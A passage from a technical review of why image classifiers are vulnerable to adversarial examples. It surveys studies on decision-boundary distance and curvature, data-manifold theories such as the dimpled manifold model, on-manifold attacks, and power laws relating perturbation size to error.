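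Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that such a split is unavoidable in some linear models. They studied models with more parameters than training examples, which can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. Among the solutions that fit perfectly, the one with the smallest weights is always vulnerable to adversarial examples, even if the true relationship between inputs and outputs is robust. Under suitable conditions, no single strength of L2 regularisation makes both ordinary and adversarial error small. Tanay and Griffin had hoped that well-chosen regularisation would remove type 2 adversarial examples, but there may be no such choice for these models.

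*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) proposes another possible cause, which does not require noisy labels. It attributes the misplaced boundary to slow, incomplete learning in off-manifold directions, which leaves networks vulnerable when the classes are hard to separate along the manifold.

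## How close the boundaries of trained networks lie

An attack such as DeepFool returns one perturbation per image. The boundary might be close in that direction but far in all others. Paiton and colleagues measured how many independent directions lead to a nearby boundary, and the boundary's shape between those directions.

### Searching in orthogonal directions

The method starts from a correctly classified test image and looks for the shortest perturbation that changes its label. It then looks for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then for one at right angles to both, and so on. Each new perturbation $\delta_m$ minimises

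$$\frac{1}{L_{CE}(x+\delta_m)} + \kappa\,\|\delta_m\|,$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class. The first term shrinks as the network becomes more wrong, and the second keeps the perturbation short. A binary search sets the balance $\kappa$ between them. The result must be misclassified, keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, and be orthogonal to all earlier perturbations. Because the search is greedy and approximate, the distances it gives are upper bounds.

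*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already estimated the number of orthogonal adversarial directions, but its procedure then clipped pixel values to the valid range, which changes a vector's direction. Paiton and colleagues checked this on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of clipped vectors was still exactly orthogonal.

The perturbations are the axes of a subspace centred on the image. To see where the boundary lies between these axes, the team located it along 100 random directions in the subspace.

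The team used two architectures on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They tested 100 images, ten from each class. They limited the search to 50 directions per image, and it reached that limit for every image.

### The distances

The study's appendix gives accuracies at several perturbation lengths for a standard and an adversarially trained network. Dividing them by clean accuracy gives the number of images, out of 100, whose boundary lies within each Euclidean length:

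| Length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A perturbation of length 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by just over one of its 255 steps. For 89 of the 100 images, the standard network has at least ten mutually orthogonal perturbations of that length or less, each of which changes the label. The distance to the boundary keeps growing after the tenth direction, but more and more slowly. Perturbations become noticeable at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the 50th for the standard one.

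The boundary is usually close between the axes too, although in a minority of cases it is much further away between two axes than along either. The average distance rises smoothly as the subspace gains dimensions. These averages probably make the boundary look somewhat closer than it is, because they leave out directions in which it lies beyond the valid pixel range. In some subspaces, these were more than half of the directions sampled for the standard network.

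The MNIST results are weaker than "largely consistent" suggests. For more than 95 per cent of the 500 digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. A perturbation of length 2 reduced a standard network's accuracy to 1.77 per cent along the first direction, but only to 93.55 per cent along the tenth. Paiton and colleagues suggest that the search is harder on MNIST because most pixels are already fully black or white, or nearly so. Even so, the results show the distance to the boundary growing slowly over dozens of directions only for CIFAR-10.

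### Training matters more than architecture

The two standard networks had almost the same boundary distances, despite their difference in size. Of the two adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet had the larger boundary distances and is also more robust. Both differences were much smaller than the gap between standard and adversarial training.

Two residual networks are a narrow sample, but *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence for the effect of adversarial training. It compared 229 models across ten architectures, including transformers. In most cases, adversarial training improved resistance to both attacks and random perturbations more than methods designed for random perturbations alone did.

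Adversarial training also changed which classes lie near an image. The wrong labels found around an image became more varied for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50, but for only six in the WideResNet.

### How curved the boundary is

A circle of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$, and a straight line has curvature zero. The decision boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier is a surface with 3,071 dimensions, and it can bend by a different amount in each. If $g$ is the logit of the correct class minus that of its rival, and $H$ is the matrix of $g$'s second derivatives, the curvature along a unit direction $u$ within the surface is

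$$-\frac{u^{\mathsf T} H u}{\|\nabla g\|}.$$

A positive value means the boundary bends around the image, while a negative value means it bends away, so that the wrong class's region bulges towards the image.

A ReLU network bends only at the joints between flat pieces, where second derivatives do not exist, so Paiton and colleagues trained networks with a smooth substitute, the ELU. They also tested their curvature formula on spheres, whose curvature is known, and it was correct to within rounding error. One earlier formula was wrong by orders of magnitude. The errors they list for another are exactly those that including one extra zero among the curvatures would produce, which would hardly matter in 3,072 dimensions.

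They measured curvature for 50 images at the boundary points along the first ten directions. The boundary had both positive and negative curvatures at every point. In standard networks, the average curvature tended to be negative, and the boundary was more curved near an image than midway between two test images. It also curved more within the subspaces found by the search than within random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially near the images. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) also reports a connection between curvature and robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

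The networks' boundaries must bend in some cross-sections for the search to find 50 directions, though they may look nearly flat in any one. In a linear classifier with ten classes, only nine independent directions change the gaps between the correct class's score and the others, so the search would run out after nine, pixel limits aside.

### Pockets, protrusions and what remains open

Paiton and colleagues argue that their results contradict two older accounts, including the idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. If they did, the distance to the boundary should change abruptly from one direction to the next, but it grows smoothly. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) had already reported that many adversarial images inhabit "relatively dense regions", where neighbouring points are mostly misclassified too. Such regions need not fill much of pixel space.

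The other picture is of a thin spike of the wrong class reaching towards the image. Sampling between the axes counts against this as well, but the paper cited for it makes a milder claim. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes natural images as surrounded by "low-density misclassified regions", meaning that the boundary is near but few directions lead to it. A 50-dimensional subspace fits that description well, and no spike is required. The paper uses the idea to build a detector, which accepts an image as natural if its label stays the same under random noise but changes after a few gradient steps. Against attackers who knew how it worked, the detector caught 49 per cent of adversarial ImageNet images while wrongly rejecting 20 per cent of natural ones.

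Paiton and colleagues measured networks after training, so their results show where the boundary lies but not why standard training left it so close. Most explanations of adversarial examples predict a close boundary, so distinguishing between them requires other evidence. To test the tilting account, for instance, we would also need to know how much natural images vary along the 50 directions.

### Why random noise still misses

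Fifty directions are plenty for an attacker, but they make up only 1.6 per cent of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. A random perturbation has, on average, 1.6 per cent of its squared length in the subspace they span, so its component there is about $\sqrt{50/3072} \approx 0.13$ times its full length. If the boundary is 0.25 away within the subspace, the noise needs a length of about 2 for that component to reach it.

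Chance exceptions practically never occur. The probability that at least half of the squared length falls within 50 given dimensions is below $10^{-285}$, by a bound in *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016).

The 50 directions are also far from typical. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if the boundary is nearly flat, the shortest successful perturbation in a random $m$-dimensional subspace is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the margin, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For 50 random dimensions on CIFAR-10, that is 7.8 times the margin. In a small CIFAR-10 network, the distances measured in random subspaces with one-hundredth of the full dimension averaged 1.10 times the prediction. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, found the same dependence on $d/m$ in the success rates of $\ell_2$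 PGD attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks.

Noise does cause some errors, and their frequency indicates how close the boundary is. For a flat boundary, if Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ causes errors at a rate $\mu$, then

$$\text{margin} = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, the worked example is a CIFAR-10 classifier that errs on 1 per cent of noisy copies of an image at $\sigma = 0.1$. The noise has a typical length of 5.54, yet the nearest error is only 0.23 away. When they compared real CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with the formula, most images fell close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained network departed from it most, with larger margins than predicted.

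### How stable a label is under noise

Researchers can also use noise to probe the other side of the boundary. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) call an input $(\gamma, \sigma)$-stable if at least a fraction $\gamma$ of its copies keep its label under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. An input's $\gamma$-persistence is the largest $\sigma$ up to which it stays stable. They mostly set $\gamma$ to 0.7, so persistence is the noise level beyond which more than 30 per cent of noisy copies start to change label.

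These are some of their averages:

| Network | Natural images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (ImageNet, goldfinch images) | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet, goldfinch images) | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels (MNIST) | 0.793 | 0.093 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units (MNIST) | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Small, lightly regularised (MNIST) | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Small, heavily regularised (MNIST) | 1.92 | 12.22 |

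In the larger networks, adversarial labels are far more fragile than natural ones. The reverse is true in the smallest networks, because fooling them takes such a large perturbation that the image ends up deep inside the wrong class.

Low persistence alone is weak evidence about the boundary's shape, because most attacks stop soon after crossing and any point near a boundary is easily pushed back over it. The path from a natural goldfinch image to an adversarial one provides better evidence. Persistence dropped abruptly at the crossing, whereas with a flat boundary it would fall to zero as the path approached and recover symmetrically on the other side. Bell and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples lie inside cones or highly curved regions, with the natural class wrapped around them.

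Paiton and colleagues measured smooth boundaries, but both studies find that the wrong class bulges towards the image. They disagree about how sharp the bulge is, and noise can make a gentle bulge look sharp. Random noise of length $L$ moves along thousands of directions at once, and the boundary recedes by about $\tfrac{1}{2}cL^2$ if it bends away with an average curvature of size $c$. With $L = 5.54$ and a curvature of only 0.01, it recedes by 0.15, which is more than the margin of many images in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Noise would therefore usually change the label of an adversarial example just across such a boundary, even without a cone.

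Bell and colleagues also estimated the angle at which straight lines between images cross the boundary. Lines from a test image to an adversarial example crossed closer to a right angle than lines between two test images, which tended to cross obliquely. A tilted boundary would produce this pattern, because the differences between natural images would run partly along it.

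## Errors on and off the data manifold

A photograph of a cup on a turntable has thousands of pixel values, but if only the turntable's angle and the lamp's brightness vary, two numbers determine them all. The possible photographs form a curved two-dimensional surface in pixel space. The manifold assumption generalizes this to natural data, which "tend to lie near a low dimensional manifold" (*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, 2013).

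CIFAR-10 images concentrate in a small part of pixel space. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculated that 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90 per cent of the variance, and 216 for 95 per cent. The manifold itself may have even fewer dimensions, because a curved surface can have far fewer dimensions than the flat subspace that contains it.

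### Why training leaves a classifier unconstrained

The training loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training images. Two classifiers that agree on the data manifold have the same loss even if they disagree everywhere else, so the data don't determine what a network does off the manifold. Its behavior there depends on its initial weights and the training algorithm.

In the worked example of boundary tilting, gradient descent left the off-manifold weight at its starting value. But engineers usually start training from random weights, and Melamed and colleagues proved that this can be enough to make a network vulnerable. They assumed that all images lie in a flat subspace through the origin, with $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions at right angles to it. Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units,

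$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x),$$

and the sign of $N(x)$ gives the class. Training changes each $w_i$ only by adding multiples of training images, which have no off-manifold component. The off-manifold part of $w_i$ therefore keeps its random starting value, however long training lasts.

These leftover values make the output change steeply off the manifold. If $k$ of the $m$ units are active for an image, then with standard initial weights the off-manifold part of the gradient almost certainly has a length of at least

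$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{2m} \cdot \frac{\ell}{d}}.$$

With half the units active and nine-tenths of the dimensions off the manifold, that is about 0.47. The output stays modest for the images nearest the boundary, because the loss flattens once the network classifies them correctly, and with a steep gradient this gives them a small margin. When $\ell$ is large compared with the number of hidden units, a single off-manifold direction can change the label of any image, provided enough of the right units are active. Images in one class move forwards along it and those in the other move backwards.

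The theorem also suggests two remedies, which are to use smaller initial weights or to apply weight decay, which shrinks the untrained parts of the weights at every step. Melamed and colleagues tested the first on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights increased the distance to the boundary off the manifold but had almost no effect on the distance along it. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, also studied two-layer ReLU networks and proved that a larger gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space increases off-manifold vulnerability without changing ordinary accuracy.

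Real images vary a little in almost every direction, so training does change the corresponding weights, though perhaps very slowly. Melamed and colleagues left curved manifolds as an open problem.

### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed that training itself draws the boundary towards the manifold. They pictured the images as a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with clusters of red and blue points arranged like the squares of a chessboard. The network they trained produced a boundary that lay almost flat along the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, rather than the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect.

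They divide training into two phases:

- **Clinging.** The initial boundary has a random position. Where it passes above the sheet, all the images are on the same side of it, so one colour is misclassified. Those images pull the boundary down towards the sheet, while the correctly classified ones have little effect. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, the pull is upwards. Within a few passes through the data, the boundary is close to the sheet nearly everywhere.
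- **Dimpling.** Training then slowly makes shallow dents in the boundary, so that it passes on the correct side of each cluster.

The dents can be shallow because the logits change steeply in the vertical direction. If the gap between them changes by 20 per unit of height, a dent 0.25 deep gives a gap of 5. Deeper dents would require sharper bends between neighbouring clusters of opposite colours. An attacker can exploit the same steepness by moving the image vertically through the shallow dent.

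This would explain why adversarial perturbations are small, and why a perturbation that makes the network label a cat "guacamole" doesn't look green. Real pictures of guacamole are far away along the sheet, but the attack moves at right angles to it, into a region of images that the network labels "guacamole" but that look nothing like it. A typical direction at right angles to the sheet spreads small changes over all the pixels, like noise. Shamir and colleagues also give a simpler reason for the noisy appearance. An $\ell_\infty$ attack changes every pixel by the same amount, including background pixels that hardly matter, whereas the $\ell_2$ perturbations they examined follow the outline of the object.

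On this account, adversarial training deepens the dents. The distance to the boundary grows in the direction perpendicular to the manifold but stays about the same along it, so the gradient should turn partly towards the manifold. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports such a turn after $\ell_2$ adversarial training. It also reports that the gradient's components along an estimated manifold look meaningful to people, while the perpendicular components resemble random noise.

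The model could also explain a strange result from 2019, in which a network trained only on mislabelled adversarial images still classified many clean images correctly. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance $\epsilon$ below each cat. The attack moves the cat down by $2\epsilon$, and the experimenters label it "guacamole". A second network trained on these images must have its boundary above the shifted cat. If its dents are also $\epsilon$ deep, the new boundary is $\epsilon$ below the original cat, where the old one was. The second network therefore classifies clean cats correctly without having seen a correctly labelled one.

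Shamir and colleagues left the transfer of attacks between networks as the main open problem and suggested that the shared shape of the manifold might help explain it.

### Testing the dimpled manifold

The two phases are easy to see in low dimensions. Shamir and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units on points along a line in a square, and on points on a flat sheet in a cube. In both cases, the boundary approached the data within a few passes and then developed dents.

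For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, only the average distance from test images to the boundary could be measured. It fell quickly over the first few passes through the training data, then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model, but the boundary was already close to the images before training, and the distance could also have fallen because the network's gradients became steeper overall.

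To compare directions on and off the manifold, they needed an estimate of it for real images. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. Small changes to the code trace out directions along the estimated manifold. The team measured how much of each adversarial perturbation lay along those directions, then ran separate attacks restricted to them:

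| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the manifold | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Perturbation's full length ÷ its on-manifold length | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random direction | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Share of the attack's effect due to the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance needed on the manifold ÷ unrestricted distance | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |

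Attacks restricted to off-manifold directions needed only 1 to 3 per cent more distance than unrestricted ones. This may be weaker support for the model than it appears, because almost any direction, including the random ones in the third row, is nearly at right angles to a surface with so few dimensions. Shamir and colleagues point out that a real preference for off-manifold directions requires a ratio above the random one. Only CIFAR-10 has a higher ratio, and the difference is small. They suggest that MNIST does not show this preference because even a linear classifier can handle it.

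The last two rows have the same problem. If the gradient were spread evenly across all directions, the on-manifold share of the effect would equal the manifold's share of the dimensions, which is 2, 4 and 2 per cent on the three datasets. The measured shares are 8, 4 and 2 per cent. Fawzi and colleagues' formula for random subspaces predicts that a restricted attack needs 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 times the usual distance. These predictions are fairly close to the measured figures except on MNIST, where the manifold is easier to attack than a random subspace.

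Adversarial perturbations lie mostly off the data manifold, as nearly all directions do. Experiments on real images give little support to the stronger claim that training makes the network especially steep in those directions.

Melamed and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish that claim either. In their networks, the off-manifold part of the weights is left over from before training, whereas in the dimpled manifold model training creates the steepness. Training can create it in the toy example because the sheet sits at height 0.5. Every image then has a third coordinate of 0.5, which lets training change the weight on that coordinate. If the sheet passed through the origin, training would not change that weight.

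When the dimpled manifold model appeared, Yannic Kilcher disagreed with it in a June 2021 video review, where he also discussed a "stretchy feature model" and shared code for a replication, according to Let's Play Index's *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*.

### Attacks that stay on the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) found that attacks confined to the data manifold can succeed, so an adversarial example doesn't have to leave it. They built a dataset called FONTS, in which a program draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and then shifts, shears, scales and rotates them. Its manifold is known exactly because every image comes from a known set of parameters. For three real datasets of handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they trained generative models to approximate the manifold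 of each class.

To attack on the manifold, they changed an image's parameters, or its code in the generative model, and let the program or model redraw it. If $\text{dec}$ is the function that draws an image from a code $z$, the attack looks for a small change $\zeta$ that makes the loss of

$$\text{dec}(z + \zeta)$$

as large as possible. The true label must stay the same, so a "5" redrawn as a convincing "6" doesn't count. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and they involved visible changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

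Stutz and colleagues also measured how far ordinary adversarial examples move from the manifold. On FONTS, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image nearly perpendicular to the manifold. A random perturbation would do much the same, because with the font and letter fixed, FONTS has only six free parameters but 784 pixels. A small random step therefore moves the image away from the manifold by about 99.6 per cent of the step's length.

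In their more informative experiment, Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. They concluded that the on-manifold adversarial examples found by deliberate search are simply generalisation errors, the mistakes a network makes on new images from the same source. Ordinary adversarial examples need some other explanation, since reducing generalisation error did not reduce them.

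Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, took this further with nearly unlimited data. They trained a ResNet-34 on about 66 million generated images of squiggly curves, 60 pixels a side, to tell whether each curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from 1,200 numbers and computes the correct label, so it can recompute the label after an attack changes those numbers.

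| Training images | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 98.75% |
| Clean | On the manifold, at the most damaging size | 94.8% |
| Clean | On the pixels, $\ell_2$ limit 0.15 | 12.86% |
| With Gaussian noise | On the pixels, $\ell_2$ limit 0.15 | 92.84% |

Restricting the attack to the manifold removed over 90 per cent of the errors. The two attacks measure size in different units, but a larger on-manifold attack would not have caused as many errors as the unrestricted one. Accuracy rose again when on-manifold changes exceeded the most damaging size, because large changes often produced curves that were easier to classify.

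Since the program computes labels, Kindermans and Staats could also estimate how near each curve was to the true class boundary, where a crossing appears or disappears. About 6 per cent of ordinary test images were within the shortest distance they measured, compared with 53 per cent of the images that the network misclassified without an attack. On-manifold adversarial errors also tended to be close to the boundary, though less so. People also find curves near the boundary hard to judge. But pixel attacks worked on almost any image, including curves with large and obvious loops.

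In their other experiment, Kindermans and Staats trained the network on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08, which thickens the manifold until it includes the attacked images. They calculated that going off the manifold explained 92 per cent of the successful pixel attacks. But noise training can also work for a reason that doesn't involve the manifold. If a flat boundary causes errors on 1.25 per cent of an image's noisy copies, then by Ford and colleagues' formula it is about 0.18 from the image, beyond the attack's limit of 0.15. Any network that handles the noise that well should resist most attacks of this size.

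The defence also becomes harder in higher dimensions. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the image width to 120 pixels, they also doubled the attack limit to keep the change per pixel the same. The noise-trained network was then 88.52 per cent accurate under a pixel attack, although on-manifold attacks had become even less effective. Noise training had also worked much less well in earlier tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kindermans and Staats attribute part of the difficulty with natural images to smaller datasets and ambiguous labels.

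### What counts as the manifold

Nobody can write down the manifold of natural photographs, so researchers have to choose a substitute. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) used different substitutes from Kindermans and Staats and reached a very different conclusion. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, they conclude that on-manifold attacks are at least as dangerous as off-manifold ones.

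One of their substitutes was a generative model, as in Stutz and colleagues' work. These are the accuracies under PGD attacks on the pixels and on the model's code:

| Dataset and training | Pixel attack | Attack on the code |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 50.18% | 8.51% |
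| ImageNet, adversarial | 38.88% | 7.23% |

The attack on the code did more damage to standard networks only on CIFAR-10, but it did far more damage to adversarially trained networks on all three datasets. However, a small change to the code can change the pixels a great deal, so the resulting perturbations are often not small in the usual sense. Adversarial training within a pixel limit gives no reason to expect protection against them.

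Their other substitute allows a fairer comparison. They ranked directions in pixel space by how much the training images of a class vary along them, and treated the top ones as on-manifold and the bottom ones as off-manifold. Perturbations of both kinds had the same maximum length. A standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 92.14 per cent on clean images to 12 per cent under attacks confined to the top 500 directions and 22 per cent under attacks confined to the bottom 500.

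The boundary tilting account predicts that the boundary is closest in directions of low variance. This is hard to reconcile with the results, in which the boundary was close in directions of both low and high variance and the attack succeeded more often in those of high variance.

The result is less of a problem for theories based on a curved manifold, because moving in a high-variance direction can still take an image off it. For example, data spread evenly around a circle vary equally in every direction in the plane, so by Xiao and colleagues' definition every step within the plane is on the manifold. But a step towards the centre leaves the circle. Some estimates give natural image classes only about 20 dimensions, so a change confined to 500 high-variance directions could easily take an image off a curved surface.

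Learned manifolds have errors of their own. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between CIFAR-10 images and their reconstructions by the autoencoder, while an unrestricted attack needed only about 0.3 to change the label. The estimated surface was therefore some 26 times further from the images than the decision boundary was. Its directions may still be roughly right, but we cannot use it to determine whether a step of 0.3 from the original image stayed on the true manifold. FONTS and the squiggles avoid this problem, but they are much simpler than photographs.

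### Measuring the inputs that a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues approached the problem from the network's side in March 2026. Instead of asking where natural images lie, they asked how large a region of pixel space a network assigns to each class. They define its perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of inputs to which it gives that class with high confidence:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

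They sample this set by starting from an image of random noise and following the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways.

The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples' variance spreads over different directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$th principal direction, it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

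Ten directions with equal variance and none in the others give a ratio of 10.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In high dimensions these distances are almost equal. The second neighbour is typically 3.5 per cent further away than the first in 20 dimensions, but only 0.14 per cent further in 500. With limited samples, the method underestimates the dimension when it is high, so the large values below are lower bounds.

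| | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | about 150 |
| Natural ImageNet images of one class | about 20 | – |
| Standard ImageNet network | over 130,000 of 150,528 | – |

Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch "exponential misalignment". They argue that it causes adversarial examples because, if the "cat" region fills nearly all of pixel space, every picture of a dog is close to it. Their theory predicts vulnerability both on and off the data manifold. Given Stutz and colleagues' results, they count this as an advantage over accounts that place adversarial examples only off the manifold.

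CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, has regions of similar size. For full-size images, the participation ratio was above 135,000, even when the caption was random letters. Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity score of at least 0.6 between image and caption. Natural images typically score about 0.3 with a short caption that describes them, so the measured region excludes most ordinary photographs of the thing described.

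They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, and random noise had to move further to reach them. The distances were similar when starting from natural images. Most samples still looked like noise, but in the most robust networks a few classes produced recognisable animals. In a network with 71.07 per cent robust accuracy, these were deer, dogs and horses, with participation ratios between 80 and 140. Another network had 43.21 per cent robust accuracy, although its ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and none of its samples were recognisable. A network can therefore gain considerable robustness while its regions remain very high-dimensional.

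### From correlation to cause

A simple geometric model supplies the causal argument. If the region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a $D$-dimensional cube, its expected squared distance from a random point is roughly

$$\frac{D - d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is an average of the ellipsoid's radii. For CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues found that the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

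How far the distance falls depends on the region's size as well as its dimension. When $d = D$ and the radii are tiny, the squared distance is still about 512. Even the large ellipsoids leave a distance of about 7. High dimension alone therefore doesn't bring a region as close as a standard network's boundary, which was within 0.25 of 98 of the 100 CIFAR-10 images that Paiton and colleagues tested.

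Calling the measured quantity a dimension is also problematic. If a network's probabilities change continuously and some input exceeds the 0.9 threshold, all sufficiently similar inputs exceed it too. The region above the threshold then has the full 3,072 dimensions in the ordinary mathematical sense, however robust the network is. The set of images that people see as a cat is also full-dimensional, because they still see a cat after a little noise is added in any direction. Comparing everything a network accepts with a collection of natural photographs therefore exaggerates the mismatch with human perception.

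The participation ratio measures how the samples spread out, which depends on where they start. Uniform random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a vulnerable network needs only a small change to become confident, the finished samples are still almost the original noise, and their ratio will be close to 3,072. A robust network requires larger changes, which can impose a common pattern on the samples and lower the ratio. Part of the correlation between distance and dimension could therefore come from the sampling method.

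A confidence threshold of 0.9 is also much stricter for robust networks than for standard ones. Salvatore and colleagues note that standard networks often give correctly classified images a confidence of at least 95 per cent, while robust networks give them about 60 to 70 per cent. Many natural images that the robust networks classify correctly therefore fall below the threshold. Multiplying a network's logits by a constant greater than 1 could also enlarge the region above the threshold without changing any margin.

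Even if the correlation had none of these problems, the causation could run the other way. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from training images, and this may also reduce the spread of confidently classified inputs. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to lower that dimension. A more direct test would shrink the regions without using adversarial examples, hold the confidence scale fixed, and measure whether the margins of natural images had grown.

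## Uncertainty between the top two answers

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) explains adversarial examples through the network's scores rather than the geometry of pixel space, the starting point for theories of tilted boundaries and data manifolds. For many images, the two highest logits are nearly equal, so a small change to the image is enough to reverse their order. Cubuk and colleagues called this an "inherent uncertainty" in the network's predictions and argued that it is the main origin of adversarial examples. They based this on a regularity they found in every classifier they tested.

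### How errors grow with the size of the perturbation

They measured adversarial error, which they defined as a network's accuracy on clean images minus its accuracy under attack. For small perturbations of size $\epsilon$, it followed a power law:

$$\text{adversarial error} \approx A\,\epsilon^{B}$$

The exponent $B$ describes how quickly the error grows as the attack gets stronger. If $B$ is 1, doubling the perturbation doubles the error, and if $B$ is 2, it quadruples the error. The constant $A$ sets the overall level of error.

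| Attack | Data | Exponent $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ImageNet | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| FGSM | MNIST | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| FGSM | MNIST with shuffled labels | 1.2 |
| PGD, 20 steps | MNIST | 1.3 |
| Least likely class | ImageNet | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Least likely class | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 1.8 to 2.5 |

The MNIST networks included linear, fully connected and convolutional models with randomly chosen architectures. For the shuffled-label test, Cubuk and colleagues assigned the digits' labels at random, trained a network until it had memorised them all, and attacked the training images. The exponent was much the same, so it can't depend on what the images show or on whether the network generalises. Only an attack that takes one step towards the class with the lowest score changed the exponent substantially.

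On ImageNet, the power law held for perturbations of size $\epsilon$ below 0.2, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. An ordinary image file stores whole numbers, so it could not record such a small change. Yet at $\epsilon = 0.2$ every ImageNet network already had an adversarial error of 10 to 25 per cent. With much larger perturbations the error levelled off. Cubuk and colleagues suspected that a separate mechanism operates there, and their theory covers only small perturbations.

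### From perturbations to logit gaps

Number the classes by score, so that $z_1 \geq z_2 \geq z_3$ and so on, and write $\Delta_{1j} = z_1 - z_j$ for the gap between the top class and the one ranked $j$th. $\Delta_{12}$ is then the logit gap. Assume that the network labels the clean image correctly. The attack moves the image a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x \text{loss}}{\|\nabla_x \text{loss}\|_2}$$

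For a small step, each logit changes in proportion to $\epsilon$. Let $\Gamma_j$ be the rate at which $z_j$ rises along this direction. As in the margin estimate from the first section, class $j$ overtakes the top class when $\epsilon$ reaches the gap divided by the rate at which it closes:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\Delta_{1j}(x)}{\Gamma_j - \Gamma_1}.$$

The network changes its answer at the smallest of these values over all $j$. On the MNIST test set, the predicted threshold was close to the true threshold whenever the true threshold was small.

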